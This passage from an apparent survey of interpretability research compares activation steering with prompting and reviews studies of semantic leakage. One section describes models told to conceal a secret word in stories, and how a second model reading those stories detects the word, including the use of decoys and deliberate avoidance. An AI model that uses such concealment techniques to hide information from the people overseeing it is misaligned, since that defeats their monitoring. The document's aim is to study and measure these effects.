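Forcing a subject or trait on a model can also make its answers less relevant or less accurate, or change the opinions it expresses on other subjects. Most studies that compare prompting and steering find that steering causes more of these side effects. But Chen, Didisheim and colleagues (2026), in *A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM*, found that a prompt disturbed many concepts it wasn't about, while steering a single feature disturbed fewer. Much of the conflict comes from differences in what the researchers measured and how strongly they intervened.

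Researchers look for side effects in the model's output by checking whether answers are still relevant and correct, and inside the model by measuring which SAE features have become more or less active. A feature can change without altering the answer, and the answer can also change because of something the SAE doesn't capture.

### Relevance and coherence

In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) tested 50 behaviors, including personality traits, public figures, misaligned behaviors such as deception, character types such as pirates, and styles such as writing in capitals. They steered Llama 3.1 8B by adding a vector at layer 15. Each vector was a difference between average activations rather than an SAE feature. For comparison, they prompted the same Llama model and a much larger GPT model with "You are" followed by a description of the persona. A judge model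 graded every answer from 0 to 100.

Topical relevance averaged 44.0 under steering, compared with 78.6 and 82.4 for the two prompted models. Coherence averaged 49.3 under steering and about 88 under prompting. Steered models often abandoned the user's question and wrote about the steered behavior instead. The unfairness of comparing a small steered model with a large prompted one can't explain the gap, since even the lower prompting score is far higher than the steering score.

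Steering did as well as prompting at producing some kinds of behavior. These are the average scores for how strongly the answers showed the target:

| Target | Steered Llama | Prompted Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviors | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Character types | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Results for styles were mixed. Steering could produce double spacing, but it often did worse than the baseline at capital letters.

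Bas and Novak's conclusion that a vector can shift a model's disposition but can't supply knowledge, such as the facts of Marie Curie's life, seems too general. Golden Gate Claude's steered answers included the bridge's toll, fog, color and cables, so a good direction for a named thing can also elicit facts about it. The vectors for public figures might have been poor directions, since each came from ten contrasting prompts at a single layer. In a test with a vegan persona, vectors built from more examples could be applied more strongly before quality collapsed.

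The average relevance of 44.0 probably overstates how much steering reduces relevance at a well-chosen strength. Bas and Novak tried strengths from 1 to 20 and describe the averages as covering all trials. If those trials include the highest strengths, where relevance and coherence approached zero, the averages include settings that nobody would use. Hallucination also lowered the relevance grade, but it was one of the target behaviors, so a vector that successfully made the model hallucinate would have received a lower score.

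Even gentle steering reduced relevance and coherence, and both kept falling as steering strength increased. The target behavior became stronger at first and then weaker.

### Accuracy on exam questions

An answer can stay on topic and still be wrong. Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026) measured accuracy in *Mind the Performance Gap* using 171 questions from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. The models reasoned in writing before choosing an answer. The researchers tried to add 14 behaviors, such as being funny, concise, empathetic or misleading.

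For steering, the researchers used Auto Steer, a tool from the interpretability company Goodfire. A user describes a behavior, and the tool generates examples with and without it, finds SAE features that distinguish the two sets, and chooses a value for each feature. For prompting, they added the description of the behavior to the question. They also tried both methods together. A judge model graded behavior and coherence from 1 to 5.

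| Model and method | Behavior | Coherence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, unmodified | 2.78 | 4.57 | 64.1% |
| Llama 8B, prompted | 2.98 | 4.63 | 66.2% |
| Llama 8B, steered | 3.34 | 2.24 | 46.3% |
| Llama 8B, both | 3.86 | 2.52 | 52.9% |
| Llama 70B, unmodified | 3.09 | 4.95 | 85.5% |
| Llama 70B, prompted | 3.11 | 4.95 | 86.9% |
| Llama 70B, steered | 3.57 | 3.89 | 73.4% |
| Llama 70B, both | 3.33 | 4.41 | 79.0% |

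Accuracy was about 20 percentage points lower with steering than with prompting on the smaller model, and about 13 points lower on the larger one. The drop was largest for emotional and creative behaviors, which are rare in ordinary exam answers. On the smaller model, accuracy was 32.2% with steering toward humor and 33.3% with steering toward emotion. With concise, diplomatic or persuasive steering, accuracy stayed above 60%.

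The worst result on the smaller model doesn't fit that pattern. Steering it to be "educational and accessible" cut accuracy to 24.7%, although that behavior seems compatible with answering exam questions. On the larger model, the same behavior left accuracy at 62.0%, while "motivational and inspiring" reduced it to 36.3%. The damage may therefore depend partly on which features the tool selected, not only on how poorly a behavior suits the task.

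Prompting for the same behaviors did not reduce accuracy, but it also barely changed the behavior, raising the grade by 0.20 on the smaller model and 0.02 on the larger one. Sprejer and colleagues argue from this comparison that steering itself must be responsible for the lost accuracy, but a method that changes behavior so little will have almost no side effects.

The combined method provides better evidence for the researchers' argument. On the smaller model, it produced more of the requested behavior than steering alone and lost less accuracy. So a model can express these behaviors strongly without losing as much accuracy as it does with steering alone. But they tested only the tool's default strength, and a weaker setting might have done much less harm.

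It's also unclear whether steering damaged the models' reasoning or only their ability to finish an answer. The least coherent responses were correct 30% to 35% of the time, compared with 70% to 90% for the most coherent. Sprejer and colleagues take this as a sign that steering disrupts the reasoning itself. But they counted a response as wrong if it lacked a properly marked answer, so a model that worked out the right choice and then rambled without marking its answer could also be marked wrong.

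### Eleven side effects at once

Yang and colleagues measured a wider range of damage. Besides relevance and fluency, they tested knowledge, truthfulness, language understanding, simple math and the ability to follow formatting instructions. They also used two measures of social bias, and checked how often the model complied with harmful requests and how often it refused harmless ones. For each of the eleven measures, they calculated the loss relative to the unmodified model, divided by the measure's range, and averaged:

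$$\text{composite side effect} = \frac{1}{11}\sum_{j=1}^{11} \frac{\text{loss}_j}{\text{range}_j}$$

A relevance loss of 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 2 therefore counts as 0.1. An improvement counts as a negative loss.

Heyman and Vandeputte trained all-layer PSR, a gated method, to imitate a prompt. It raised the grade for including the concept by 1.20 on Gemma-2-2B and 1.30 on Gemma-2-9B. Its composite side effects were 0.11 and 0.12, meaning that the measures got worse by an average of 11% to 12% of their ranges. Every steering method that expressed the concept more strongly than prompting did also had a larger composite side effect. Someone who wants more of a concept than the prompt delivers could still choose steering and accept the larger side effects.

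Prompting here means the prompts that a language model wrote for each concept. The fixed instruction again lost more relevance, and by a wider margin on Gemma-2-9B than on the smaller model. These are the changes on Gemma-2-9B for 50 concepts:

| Method | Concept gained | Relevance lost | Fluency lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written for the concept | 1.08 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Fixed prompt with the concept filled in | 1.45 | 0.51 | −0.03 |
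| All-layer PSR | 1.41 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| SAE feature | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.23 |

All-layer PSR included the concept nearly as strongly as the fixed prompt and lost less than half as much relevance. Some of the fixed prompt's loss probably came from the model following instructions, since the prompt required content about the concept "even if it is not related to the question." The SAE feature had the worst tradeoff, losing more relevance than it gained in concept inclusion. The written prompt increased concept inclusion much more than the SAE feature did and lost very little relevance.

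Asking the questions in other languages usually made the losses bigger. Yang and colleagues applied strengths chosen on English questions to questions in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. On the smaller model, the concept generally stayed about as prominent, but the relevance loss rose from 0.15 to 0.31 for the SAE feature and from 0.11 to 0.20 for the written prompt. Someone who tunes an intervention only on English could therefore underestimate its side effects in other languages.

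The composite side effect is an average of eleven measures, so it depends on how each is weighted. Yang and colleagues tested how much the weights matter by drawing a million random sets of them. When every set of weights was equally likely, more than 99.8% of draws on each model had no alternative that beat the written prompt on both concept and composite side effect. When the draws put most of the weight on a few measures, the figure fell to 89% on the smaller model and 92% on the larger one. A user who cares about only one or two kinds of damage might therefore reach a different conclusion.

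Weak steering sometimes improved other measures, and on Gemma-2-2B some methods raised MMLU accuracy. When the researchers reversed the direction of the vectors, the gains disappeared or turned into losses. They interpret this as evidence that the concept is connected to the ability being tested, because if small disturbances helped in general, they should help in both directions. A chance gain would also tend to disappear on a second measurement, so the gains that turned into losses are the better evidence.

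Researchers need a meaningless vector of the same length as the concept vector to separate the concept's effect from that of any equally large disturbance. Yang and colleagues included a vector made from randomly relabeled examples, and it did almost no damage. But that vector may have been short unless they rescaled it, because it is the difference between the averages of two random halves of the same examples, and those averages are similar. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) uses controls matched for length.

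### Opinions on other topics

The concern that steering one concept may change another goes back to the first quantitative tests on Claude 3 Sonnet, the model behind Golden Gate Claude. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) tested 29 features, most related to social bias or political views, at nine strengths between −20 and 20. Accuracy on MMLU and on medical research questions held up between −5 and 5 for essentially all features, but fell sharply outside that range.

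The model could drift off topic even within this range, where accuracy remained good. In *Appendix to “Evaluating Feature Steering”*, Durmus (2024) gives an example in which the model had to complete a sentence about asking a nurse a question. Without steering, it offered several completions, some with "he" and some with "she". With a feature for awareness of gender bias set to 5, which is within the range, it already showed topic fixation, following its one completion with an explanation that nursing has historically been a female-dominated field. At 12, it discussed the shortage of men in elementary teaching and never completed the sentence.

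If these strengths are multiples of a feature's maximum, as in Templeton and colleagues' work, then their clamp on the bridge feature at ten times its maximum was twice the upper end of the usable range. At that strength, the model could have written fluently about the bridge while scoring noticeably lower on exams.

Steering a feature also affected biases and opinions that its label didn't mention. As the steering strength of the gender-bias feature increased from −5 to 5, the model's gender-bias score rose by 10% and its age-bias score by 13%. A feature for opposing abortion increased anti-immigration answers by about 22 percentage points, compared with about 4 points for a feature about immigrants taking jobs. The abortion feature did not appear to be active on text about immigration, so the text a feature is active on doesn't reliably predict what steering it will change.

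Turning up a feature for considering multiple perspectives had a beneficial side effect, reducing bias scores in all nine categories tested without lowering accuracy on the bias questions. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) found significant links in 33% to 50% of the pairs of behaviors it tested, so steering one behavior often affects others.

Prompts had similar effects on other topics. The researchers gave Claude instructions to hold various views on abortion or immigration, then asked it about both. The table compares the resulting changes, in percentage points, with those from the abortion feature:

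| Change in the intervention | Change on its own topic | Change on the other topic |
|---|---|---|
| Feature for opposing abortion, from −5 to 5 | +50 | +22 |
| Prompt, generally for to generally against abortion | +70 | +35 |
| Prompt, strongly for to strongly against abortion | +55 | +8 |
| Prompt, generally for immigration to cautious about it | +48 | +22 |
| Prompt, strongly for to strongly against immigration | +49 | +12 |

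The change on the other topic was 43% as large as the intended change for the feature, and between 14% and 50% as large for the prompts. Anthropic called the two methods comparable in this respect. A more precise comparison isn't justified, because the researchers estimated each probability from only ten samples per question and the prompts' spillover depended heavily on their wording.

It is also debatable whether a change in immigration answers counts as a side effect of an abortion prompt. Views on the two issues tend to go together in training text, so a prompt to oppose abortion is some evidence that the person the model is imitating also opposes immigration. But this correlation doesn't explain why Claude chose anti-immigration answers 41% of the time with the prompt that strongly supported abortion rights, compared with 16% with the milder version.

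### A prompt that moved other economic concepts

Economists increasingly use prompted language models to simulate investors, and an instruction such as "be more risk-averse" is supposed to change only the investor's attitude to risk. Chen and colleagues tested this on Gemma-2-9B. They asked the model to choose between a fund that tracks the US stock market and US government bonds, and to answer with a single digit. In one version, they told it to be more risk-averse by a given percentage, such as 10% or 20%. In the other, they left the prompt unchanged and added the direction of a feature labeled "avoidance and caution in various contexts".

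Both methods made the model more likely to choose bonds. The probability rose smoothly with strength under feature steering, but it jumped under prompting. The jumps remained when the researchers used percentages between −10 and 10, and when they repeated the test with a much larger model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

Part of the smoothness came from how the researchers set the steering strengths. If $p_0$ is the original probability of the answer that steering should favor, a setting of $t\%$ aims to move it $t\%$ of the way to certainty:

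$$\pi_t = p_0 + \frac{t}{100}(1-p_0), \qquad \alpha_t = \frac{\mathrm{logit}(\pi_t) - \mathrm{logit}(p_0)}{g}$$

Here $\mathrm{logit}$ turns a probability into log-odds, $g$ is the measured change in log-odds per unit of steering near zero, and $\alpha_t$ is the amount of steering to add. Suppose the original chance of choosing bonds is 20%. The target at a setting of 50% is a 60% chance, which requires a shift of about 1.8 in log-odds. If $g$ is 0.05, the researchers add the direction at a strength of about 36.

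The researchers therefore spaced the steps on the steering scale according to the model's own response. They did not calibrate the percentages in the prompts this way, and there is no reason to expect a model to respond exactly twice as strongly to "20% more risk-averse" as to "10%". Steering does have a real advantage, since a vector can have any length while a prompt has to consist of words. But the difference in smoothness would look smaller if the researchers had also ordered and spaced the prompts by their effects.

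To look for side effects inside the model, Chen and colleagues sorted 7,278 SAE features into 46 economic topics and measured how each topic's total activation changed. When they prompted the model for 100% more risk aversion, the risk-aversion topic changed most, but others also changed, including passive investing and beta, a measure of how strongly an investment moves with the market. The largest side effect was about half the size of the intended change.

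That finding is weaker evidence against prompting than it first appears. Index funds and market risk are relevant to the choice the model faced, so a more cautious investor might well think about them differently. Adding almost any sentence to a prompt will also change some features. The researchers could have measured this effect by adding an irrelevant sentence of the same length, but they report no such control.

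They also show the topic changes only for prompting. Steering would appear to change little besides the chosen feature at the layer where it is applied, almost by construction, because the researchers add only that feature's direction. The later layers then process the altered activations and can activate other concepts. Anthropic found that steering a single feature, one for abortion, can strongly affect answers on another topic.

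### When risk doesn't matter

Chen and colleagues' better evidence comes from the model's answers. They asked it to choose between two equally risky projects, worth $12 million and $7 million after costs. An investor should choose the more valuable one however much they dislike risk. The model always did so under feature steering, but under prompting it eventually switched to the worse project as the prompts demanded more caution. Similarly, when asked how interest rates affect bond prices, the model answered correctly under steering but incorrectly under some prompts.

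This tests leakage because it applies a concept to questions where the concept is irrelevant. The researchers took the steering strengths from the earlier investment choice, so they didn't avoid errors by steering too weakly to have an effect. However, the evidence comes from one model, one feature and a few questions. Each answer was also a single digit, which left the steered model no room to discuss caution.

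The same contrast appeared when the researchers tried to make the model less optimistic about 2.1 million news alerts on US companies. The unmodified model classified 67.6% of them as good news for the company's stock. Steering down a feature for positive sentiment gradually reduced this share to 58.4%. Prompting the model to be more negative reduced it to between 0% and 0.2%.

The researchers then simulated buying stocks with good news and betting against those with bad news. They measured performance with the Sharpe ratio, which is average return relative to its volatility. Steering downward raised the ratio from 4.24 to 4.51, while the most extreme prompts reduced it to 0.28 and 1.67. These low ratios were to be expected, because the prompts had overshot so far that the model called almost nothing good news, which left the strategy with almost nothing to buy.

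The prompts overshot less in the optimistic direction. When the researchers asked for 30% more optimism, 84.8% of alerts counted as good news. The average daily return was 2.4 percentage points higher after good news than after bad news, compared with 1.9 points for the unmodified model. So a prompt can change how optimistic the model is without destroying the information in its classifications, although the size of the change is hard to control.

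### Which comparisons are fair

Differences in the strength of the interventions account for much of the disagreement between the studies. In each study, the method that changed the model's behavior more also caused more damage. That method was steering on exam questions and prompting on news alerts, where prompting changed the classifications far more than steering did. Both results would follow if larger changes cause more damage regardless of method. Neither result shows which method does less damage for the same effect.

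Yang and colleagues come closest to a fair comparison of outputs, because they plot side effects against how strongly each method expresses the concept, across a range of strengths. In their results, a well-written prompt has the advantage. Bas and Novak compare steered and prompted Llama fairly in one respect, since they use the same model and targets for both, but they average relevance and coherence without matching the two methods for strength.

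Chen and colleagues and Yang and colleagues both steered Gemma-2-9B at layer 20 with features from Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs, so the choice of model can't explain why their results were so different. Their tasks differed, however. Yang and colleagues had the model write answers of up to 128 tokens and looked for a strength at which a judge would notice the concept. Chen and colleagues mostly read the probabilities of a single-character answer, which weaker steering can change. When they did steer hard enough to make a topic obvious in generated text, they had to limit the strength because the model stopped writing coherently at extreme values.

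This difference also helps explain why steering had a gradual effect in the investment test but a sudden one in the Eiffel Tower experiments. A probability can rise smoothly from 40% to 60%, while the model's most likely answer switches abruptly at 50%. In a longer answer, where one mention leads to more, a small increase in steering strength could change the whole text.

Side effects also depend on the kind of target. A preference such as risk aversion can appear in which option the model picks, without any extra words, and a personality trait can affect the tone of an explanation that still answers the question. A named thing such as a bridge usually has to be mentioned in the text, so forcing it into an unrelated answer tends to make that answer less relevant, even if steering causes no other problems. Steering risk aversion without side effects is therefore weak evidence that the same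 can be done with a bridge feature.

Comparing feature readings from a prompted model with output scores from a steered one isn't fair, because they measure different things. To compare internal side effects, researchers could adjust a prompt and a steered feature until both produced the same probability of choosing bonds, then read the features at a later layer in each case. A third version, with an irrelevant sentence added to the prompt, would show how much the features change when the text changes but the preference doesn't.

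## What irrelevant words in a prompt reveal about how models weigh instructions

An irrelevant sentence in a prompt can change a model's answer even when nothing in the prompt asks the model to use it. So when a model keeps bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge after the instruction "always mention the Golden Gate Bridge", the instruction may be only part of the reason. Naming the bridge without that instruction might also have influenced the model's answers.

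### Semantic leakage

In *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?*, Gonen, Blevins and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4o the opening "He likes yellow. He works as a", and the model continued with "school bus driver." They call this semantic leakage, meaning that words in a prompt pull the answer toward related ideas more strongly than they would in natural text. A prompt about a man who likes koalas produced eucalyptus leaves as his favorite food. A prompt about a woman who "got cold feet" before a speech produced a continuation in which she hurt her ankle the next day, so a word can influence the answer even through a meaning it doesn't have in the sentence.

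The test for this effect used 109 prompts, each paired with a control that left out the irrelevant concept. One prompt might be "He likes koalas. His favorite food is", and its control "His favorite food is". Software then compared both answers with the word "koalas" for similarity in meaning. The Leak-Rate is the share of pairs in which the answer to the longer prompt is closer to the concept than the control's answer, with ties counted as half. A model with no leakage would score about 50%. All 13 GPT and Llama models scored higher, between 61% and 86% depending on the model and the measure of similarity.

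A Leak-Rate of 75% could mean that only half of the answers leaked, since the other half would add 25 points if they fell evenly on either side. Gonen and colleagues also chose concepts with strong associations, so their rates don't measure how often leakage happens in ordinary use. But the effect isn't an artifact of the software, because it also appeared when two people who didn't know the purpose of the study compared the answers of Llama 3 70B Instruct. Their judgments gave a Leak-Rate of 66.7%, somewhat below the software's 71% to 77%.

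Llama models with instruction training generally leaked more than the same models without it. On one measure, the leak rate for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 rose from 69.6% to 78.1%. Gonen and colleagues suspect that this training rewards specific answers over generic ones, and a leaked association makes an answer more specific. The training might also lead a model to treat details in a prompt as if they were included for a reason.

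A model can have a low Leak-Rate because it ignores context rather than because it has good judgment. Smilga (2025), in *Scaling Down Semantic Leakage*, tested Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and found that the smallest generally leaked least, although the rate didn't rise steadily with size. When "She saw a" followed a sentence about the color of a house, the smallest model ignored that sentence and continued with "tree in the yard" whatever the color was. The largest model continued with a ghostly figure for a charcoal black house and a squirrel on the roof for a chestnut brown one.

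### When the concept belongs to someone else

The bus driver answer may be defensible. If the only information given about a man is that he likes yellow, the model might predict a job that fits that preference. The prediction is far-fetched, but it does use information about the right person.

*Guilt by Association* (Chen, West and Gonen, 2026) tested this defense by linking the concept to one person and then prompting about another, as in "Henry likes koalas. Michael's favorite food is". All nine models still had Leak-Rates above 50%, and four leaked more than when the whole prompt was about one person.

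Gender stereotypes showed the same effect. The researchers told models that someone had shopped at a cosmetics store, or had only walked past one, and asked for the person's likely gender. Models answered "female" 34.8% of the time when the person only passed something stereotypically female, compared with 14.2% for a control sentence about walking down the street. Across 124 concepts, being near the concept had 73% of the effect of engaging with it. In four models without instruction training, the description alone also shifted the odds of "she" or "he" as the next word. The average shift toward the stereotype was 0.81 in log-odds for engaging with the concept and 0.66 for being near it, enough to nearly double the odds.

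Chen, West and Gonen conclude that leakage isn't caused by models building a profile of one person. The koala results support this well, but they don't rule out a looser explanation, that models treat whatever the prompt mentions as relevant. A human reader might also wonder why the prompt brought up Henry and his koalas.

### A secret word and a story

A stricter test is to forbid the concept altogether. In *Can You Keep a Secret?*, Holtzman and West (2026) gave a model a secret word in its system prompt, told it not to mention or hint at the word, and asked for a short story. The 15 secret words included "violin", "patience" and "copper". A second copy of the model then read two stories, whose prompts had contained different secret words, and had to pick the one that went with a given word. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

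No story contained its secret word, but the reader could often tell which story was which. The table shows how often the reader chose correctly. The last column covers stories in which the model had to avoid every theme, image and word choice associated with the secret.

| Writer | Don't reveal, word in system prompt | Don't reveal, word in user's message | Actively hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 | 79.3% | 88.6% | 26.7% |
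| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.1% | 79.5% | 25.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 77.6% | 93.6% | 47.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.5% | 86.9% | 26.0% |
| Grok 4 | 63.9% | – | 30.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.6% | – | 21.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.9% | 55.5% | 8.8% |

Some of the hints were blatant. When the secret word was "lighthouse", Opus wrote about an old man who climbs a spiral staircase every evening to polish a great lens. When it was "violin", Sonnet described a slender stringed instrument and its bow. In a separate test, the reader had up to 20 guesses with no list of candidates, and it named Opus's exact word in 14 of 30 trials.

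Each percentage in the first column comes from about 420 comparisons that reuse the same 15 stories. The significance tests treat these comparisons as independent, so they overstate the certainty of the results. Stronger evidence comes from repeating the experiment with 15 nouns drawn at random from a frequency list. The reader was still right 60% to 70% of the time for Llama 4, Opus, DeepSeek and Sonnet. Opus also matched DeepSeek's stories more accurately (87%) than DeepSeek did, so the clues don't depend on a quirk shared by writer and reader.

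Telling the model to keep the word secret usually made the word harder to guess. When the system prompt gave the word without asking for secrecy, the reader identified it 97% to 100% of the time for Llama 4, DeepSeek, Sonnet and GPT-5.4. Asking for secrecy lowered this by 20 to 27 percentage points for Llama 4, DeepSeek and Sonnet. Opus was the exception, at 78% with or without the request. It wrote less obviously about the word to begin with, so the instruction had less to remove, but it still had no effect.

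GPT-5.4 was an exception in the opposite direction. The request for secrecy lowered its score from 99% to 42%. A score below chance (50%) means that the reader tended to pick the wrong story, not that the secret was well kept. GPT-5.4 also scored below chance on the random nouns (41%) and on words it had chosen itself (33%), so this was probably not an accident of the first 15 stories. Its stories seem to avoid the secret, but the trace was faint. The score was 43% with Opus as the reader and exactly 50% with DeepSeek.

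### Hiding the word

Telling the models to hide the word turned this slight avoidance into a strong one. Six of the seven models scored well below chance, and only DeepSeek stayed close to 50%. For the secret "patience", Opus wrote about a man who hurls a plate at the kitchen wall and then drives off at over ninety. A reader asked which of two stories went with "patience" would naturally choose the other one. Someone who knew this pattern could reverse the reader's choices and be right 91% of the time for GPT-5.4.

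Sonnet's attempts to hide its word left an even odder clue. It set 10 or 11 of its 15 stories in a lighthouse regardless of the word, except when the word was "lighthouse". Then it wrote about a hospital waiting room. One story would reveal little, but someone who had read several could spot the exception.

Active hiding made the word much harder to name. With up to 20 free guesses, readers found the exact word in 2 of 210 trials, compared with 45 of 210 under the ordinary request for secrecy. So the strong instruction protects a secret from someone who has no idea what it is, but not from someone who suspects a particular word and knows to look for avoidance. Telling the reader to look for conspicuous absences worked much less well than reversing its choices, and brought the score above chance only for Opus (60%) and Grok (70%).

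### Where the secret had room to leak

Short jokes revealed nothing about the secret word, with scores between 46% and 55%. Opus told the same joke about atoms for 11 of the 15 secret words. For DeepSeek and Sonnet, longer jokes with three or four paragraphs of setup leaked about as much as stories did. In five-paragraph essays on a topic of the model's choice, only Llama 4 clearly leaked the secret, writing about live music when the word was "violin."

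Writing a story, unlike repeating a stock joke, requires many choices, such as where it happens, who is in it and what they are holding. Often several options would work equally well, so a slight influence from the secret can determine which one the model picks.

Larger models leaked more. Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters showed no detectable leakage, while one with 70 billion reached 84%. Gemma 3 models scored 59% at 4 billion parameters and 83% to 84% at 12 and 27 billion. Holtzman and West suggest that larger models attend better to a system prompt throughout a long text and write more varied stories, which a secret can influence in more ways. Smilga's small model, which put a tree in every yard, is consistent with both suggestions.

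### Giving the model a decoy

In another version, the system prompt told the model to avoid thinking about the secret by focusing on a second, decoy word, which was also banned from the story. For Llama 4, the reader's score for the real secret fell to 51%, and the reader matched stories to the decoy 71% of the time. For DeepSeek and Opus, the score for the real secret fell by 16 to 19 points, and the decoy leaked somewhat instead. The instruction had little effect on Sonnet.

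Holtzman and West interpret this as a sign that leakage depends on what the model attends to while writing. They also note that no story gave away both words. Readers with free guesses found the real secret in 12 of 75 trials and the decoy in 9, but never found both in the same trial. Even if the two were unrelated, readers would find both in only one or two trials on average, and there would be about a one-in-five chance that they never did. The result is therefore weak evidence that a story can hint at only one word.

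The drop in leakage of the real secret is more informative than the leakage of the decoy, because the secret was still in the prompt with the same prohibition. The model was instructed to focus on the decoy, so it may have filled the story with related images partly because it was following that instruction.

### Three explanations

A subject mentioned in a prompt could spread into answers where it doesn't belong for three reasons, and more than one may apply at once. The model may follow an instruction everywhere because the prompt doesn't limit its scope. It may treat everything in the prompt as relevant. Or words in the prompt may make related words more likely through processes more basic than instruction following.

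Instruction-following is enough to explain the prompted Eiffel Tower model and perhaps, depending on how the edited prompt was worded, Grok's replies about South Africa. But it can't explain the school bus driver answer, because that prompt didn't tell the model to mention yellow things, or why a model hints at a word it was told to keep secret. Instructions did matter in the secret-word tests, where asking for secrecy lowered the scores of every model in the main comparison except Opus.

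Assumed relevance fits the higher Leak-Rates of instruction-trained models. It also fits the secret-word experiment, though less obviously. The prompts there contained little except the secret and a request for a story, so the secret was the only material available to the model. Holtzman and West acknowledge that other influences in a longer prompt might mask the secret.

Models discount some irrelevant text, so the strongest version of assumed relevance, in which everything in a prompt counts equally, is wrong. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) added irrelevant text to science and trivia questions. Text from a collection of math problems changed the models' accuracy and confidence less than text from the same field as the question. Association also predicts this difference, however, because a math problem has few connections to a question about biology.

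### Evidence for association

The best evidence for association comes from prompts containing plainly irrelevant words. Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Llama See, Llama Do*, put "The capital of Canada is Ottawa" before a question about the color of mangoes, and "Ottawa" became a more likely answer. A single random word, such as "Promotion", had the same kind of effect. Such words usually start with a probability between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000, and including them in the prompt can raise it by a factor of 10 to 100. They mostly remain unlikely, but the increase occurred in every model tested, both with and without instruction training.

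Niu and colleagues then looked for the attention heads responsible, the separate units through which attention works. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 of them, and they found that 36 accounted for most of the effect on questions about capital cities. Switching these off lowered the distracting word's average rank among possible next tokens from about 38th to about 1,290th, close to its rank with no distraction, and had little effect on the model's other abilities. Other kinds of question involved different sets of heads, making up 3% to 11% of the total.

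This explains why a word becomes more likely, but the secret-word stories never used the word itself, only its associates, such as the bow and the strings. *The Intrusion Pathway* (Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to explaining those. It studies prompts such as "Computers are useful" followed by "The capital of Germany is", where the irrelevant sentence lowers the model's score for "Berlin". In the heads most closely linked to this drop, some attention moved from the question to the irrelevant sentence. These heads then pushed the output toward words in that sentence and their associates, and supported the correct answer less.

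Other heads, which find the answer when the prompt contains it, largely put little attention on the irrelevant sentence. One part of a model can therefore treat a sentence as irrelevant while another part still carries its content into the answer. This suggests that association runs alongside judgments about relevance, since the result would be hard to explain if a single such judgment controlled the whole model.

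Kukreja and colleagues tested the heads' role by preventing about ten of them, or 1% of the total, from attending to the added text. This recovered 57% of the accuracy lost to irrelevant text on four tasks and preserved most of the benefit of helpful text. The other 43% of the loss must have other causes. They analyzed individual heads on short factual answers, so applying the results to stories about violins is an inference.

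### Why a prohibition can still shape the text

A prohibition has to name or describe what it forbids, which puts the concept into the prompt. If a word's presence is enough to make related words more likely, a prohibition such as OpenAI's instruction against goblins both discourages the forbidden topic and makes words related to it more likely.

In *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026) compared prompts that asked for a concept, forbade it or left it out. For example, they asked Llama-3.1-8B to describe an arctic environment, with or without an instruction not to mention white bears. They trained classifiers to detect the concept in the model's activations. The concept was most detectable when the prompt asked for it, somewhat less so when the prompt forbade it, and much less so when the prompt left it out.

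Part of this result was to be expected, because one version of the classifier read activations averaged over all the tokens, so any forbidden word in the prompt contributed directly. When the classifier read only the last token, the trace of a forbidden concept peaked in the early layers and then faded. The answers themselves are better evidence that the concept had an effect. Those written under a prohibition were closer in meaning to the forbidden concept than answers to prompts that left it out, though by only 0.012 on the similarity scale. In one of the clearer cases, a model told not to mention self-harm wrote about crisis management and safety planning.

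Psychologists have found that people who try not to think of a white bear may think of it more. In *Don't Think of the White Bear*, Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025) report a similar rebound in language models. They gave nine open models prompts containing "do not mention X", followed by filler text of varying length. The models were more likely to produce the forbidden word soon after the instruction than after a long stretch of filler, except for GPT-OSS-20B, which showed little or no such effect. A small number of attention heads in the middle layers accounted for most of the increase.

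Mann and colleagues' results don't establish that the words "do not" backfired. They compared the prohibition with the same prompt after much more filler and with a neutral prompt that had no such instruction, but not with a prompt that mentioned the word without forbidding it. Without that comparison, the ordinary tendency to repeat recent words explains the result just as well. Ramnauth and Scassellati found that forbidding a concept generally left a weaker trace than asking for it. So a prohibition seems to reduce the effect of mentioning a concept without fully canceling it.

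The log-odds used earlier for prompts and steering show why full cancellation is difficult. In this invented example, the presence of "violin" in a prompt adds 2 to the log-odds of related words such as "bow":

| Instruction | Effect of presence | Effect of instruction | Net shift for "bow" | Odds of "bow" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Don't reveal the word | +2 | −1 | +1 | 2.7 times as high |
| Actively hide it | +2 | −4 | −2 | about one seventh as high |
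| Perfect secrecy | +2 | −2 | 0 | unchanged |

The instruction can make "violin" so unlikely that it never appears, and still leave a trace in related words. To remove that trace, the model would have to offset the instruction's influence on every related word by the right amount. But it can't compare its draft with the story it would have written without the secret, because it doesn't have that story. Correcting too little produces the bow and the strings, and correcting too much produces the furious man with the plate.

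### Irrelevant personas and stored memories

Prompts in everyday use contain plenty of irrelevant text that the model hasn't been told to use or avoid. For example, operators often begin a system prompt by giving the model a persona. *Principled Personas* (2025) tested what happens when the persona includes details that shouldn't affect the task, such as a name or a favorite color. These details often made performance worse, even in the largest models. *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) discusses those results and puts the largest drops at 30 percentage points. Attempts to make models ignore the details helped the most capable models but often failed with smaller ones.

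The effect of stored memories is closer to topic fixation, because they can make a chatbot return to one of the user's interests whatever the user asks. In *OP-Bench*, Hu, Long and colleagues (2026) created 1,700 test questions from long conversations with 20 users. In one case, a user who often talks about cooking asks a technical question about HTTP, the protocol browsers use to load web pages, and a good answer wouldn't mention cooking.

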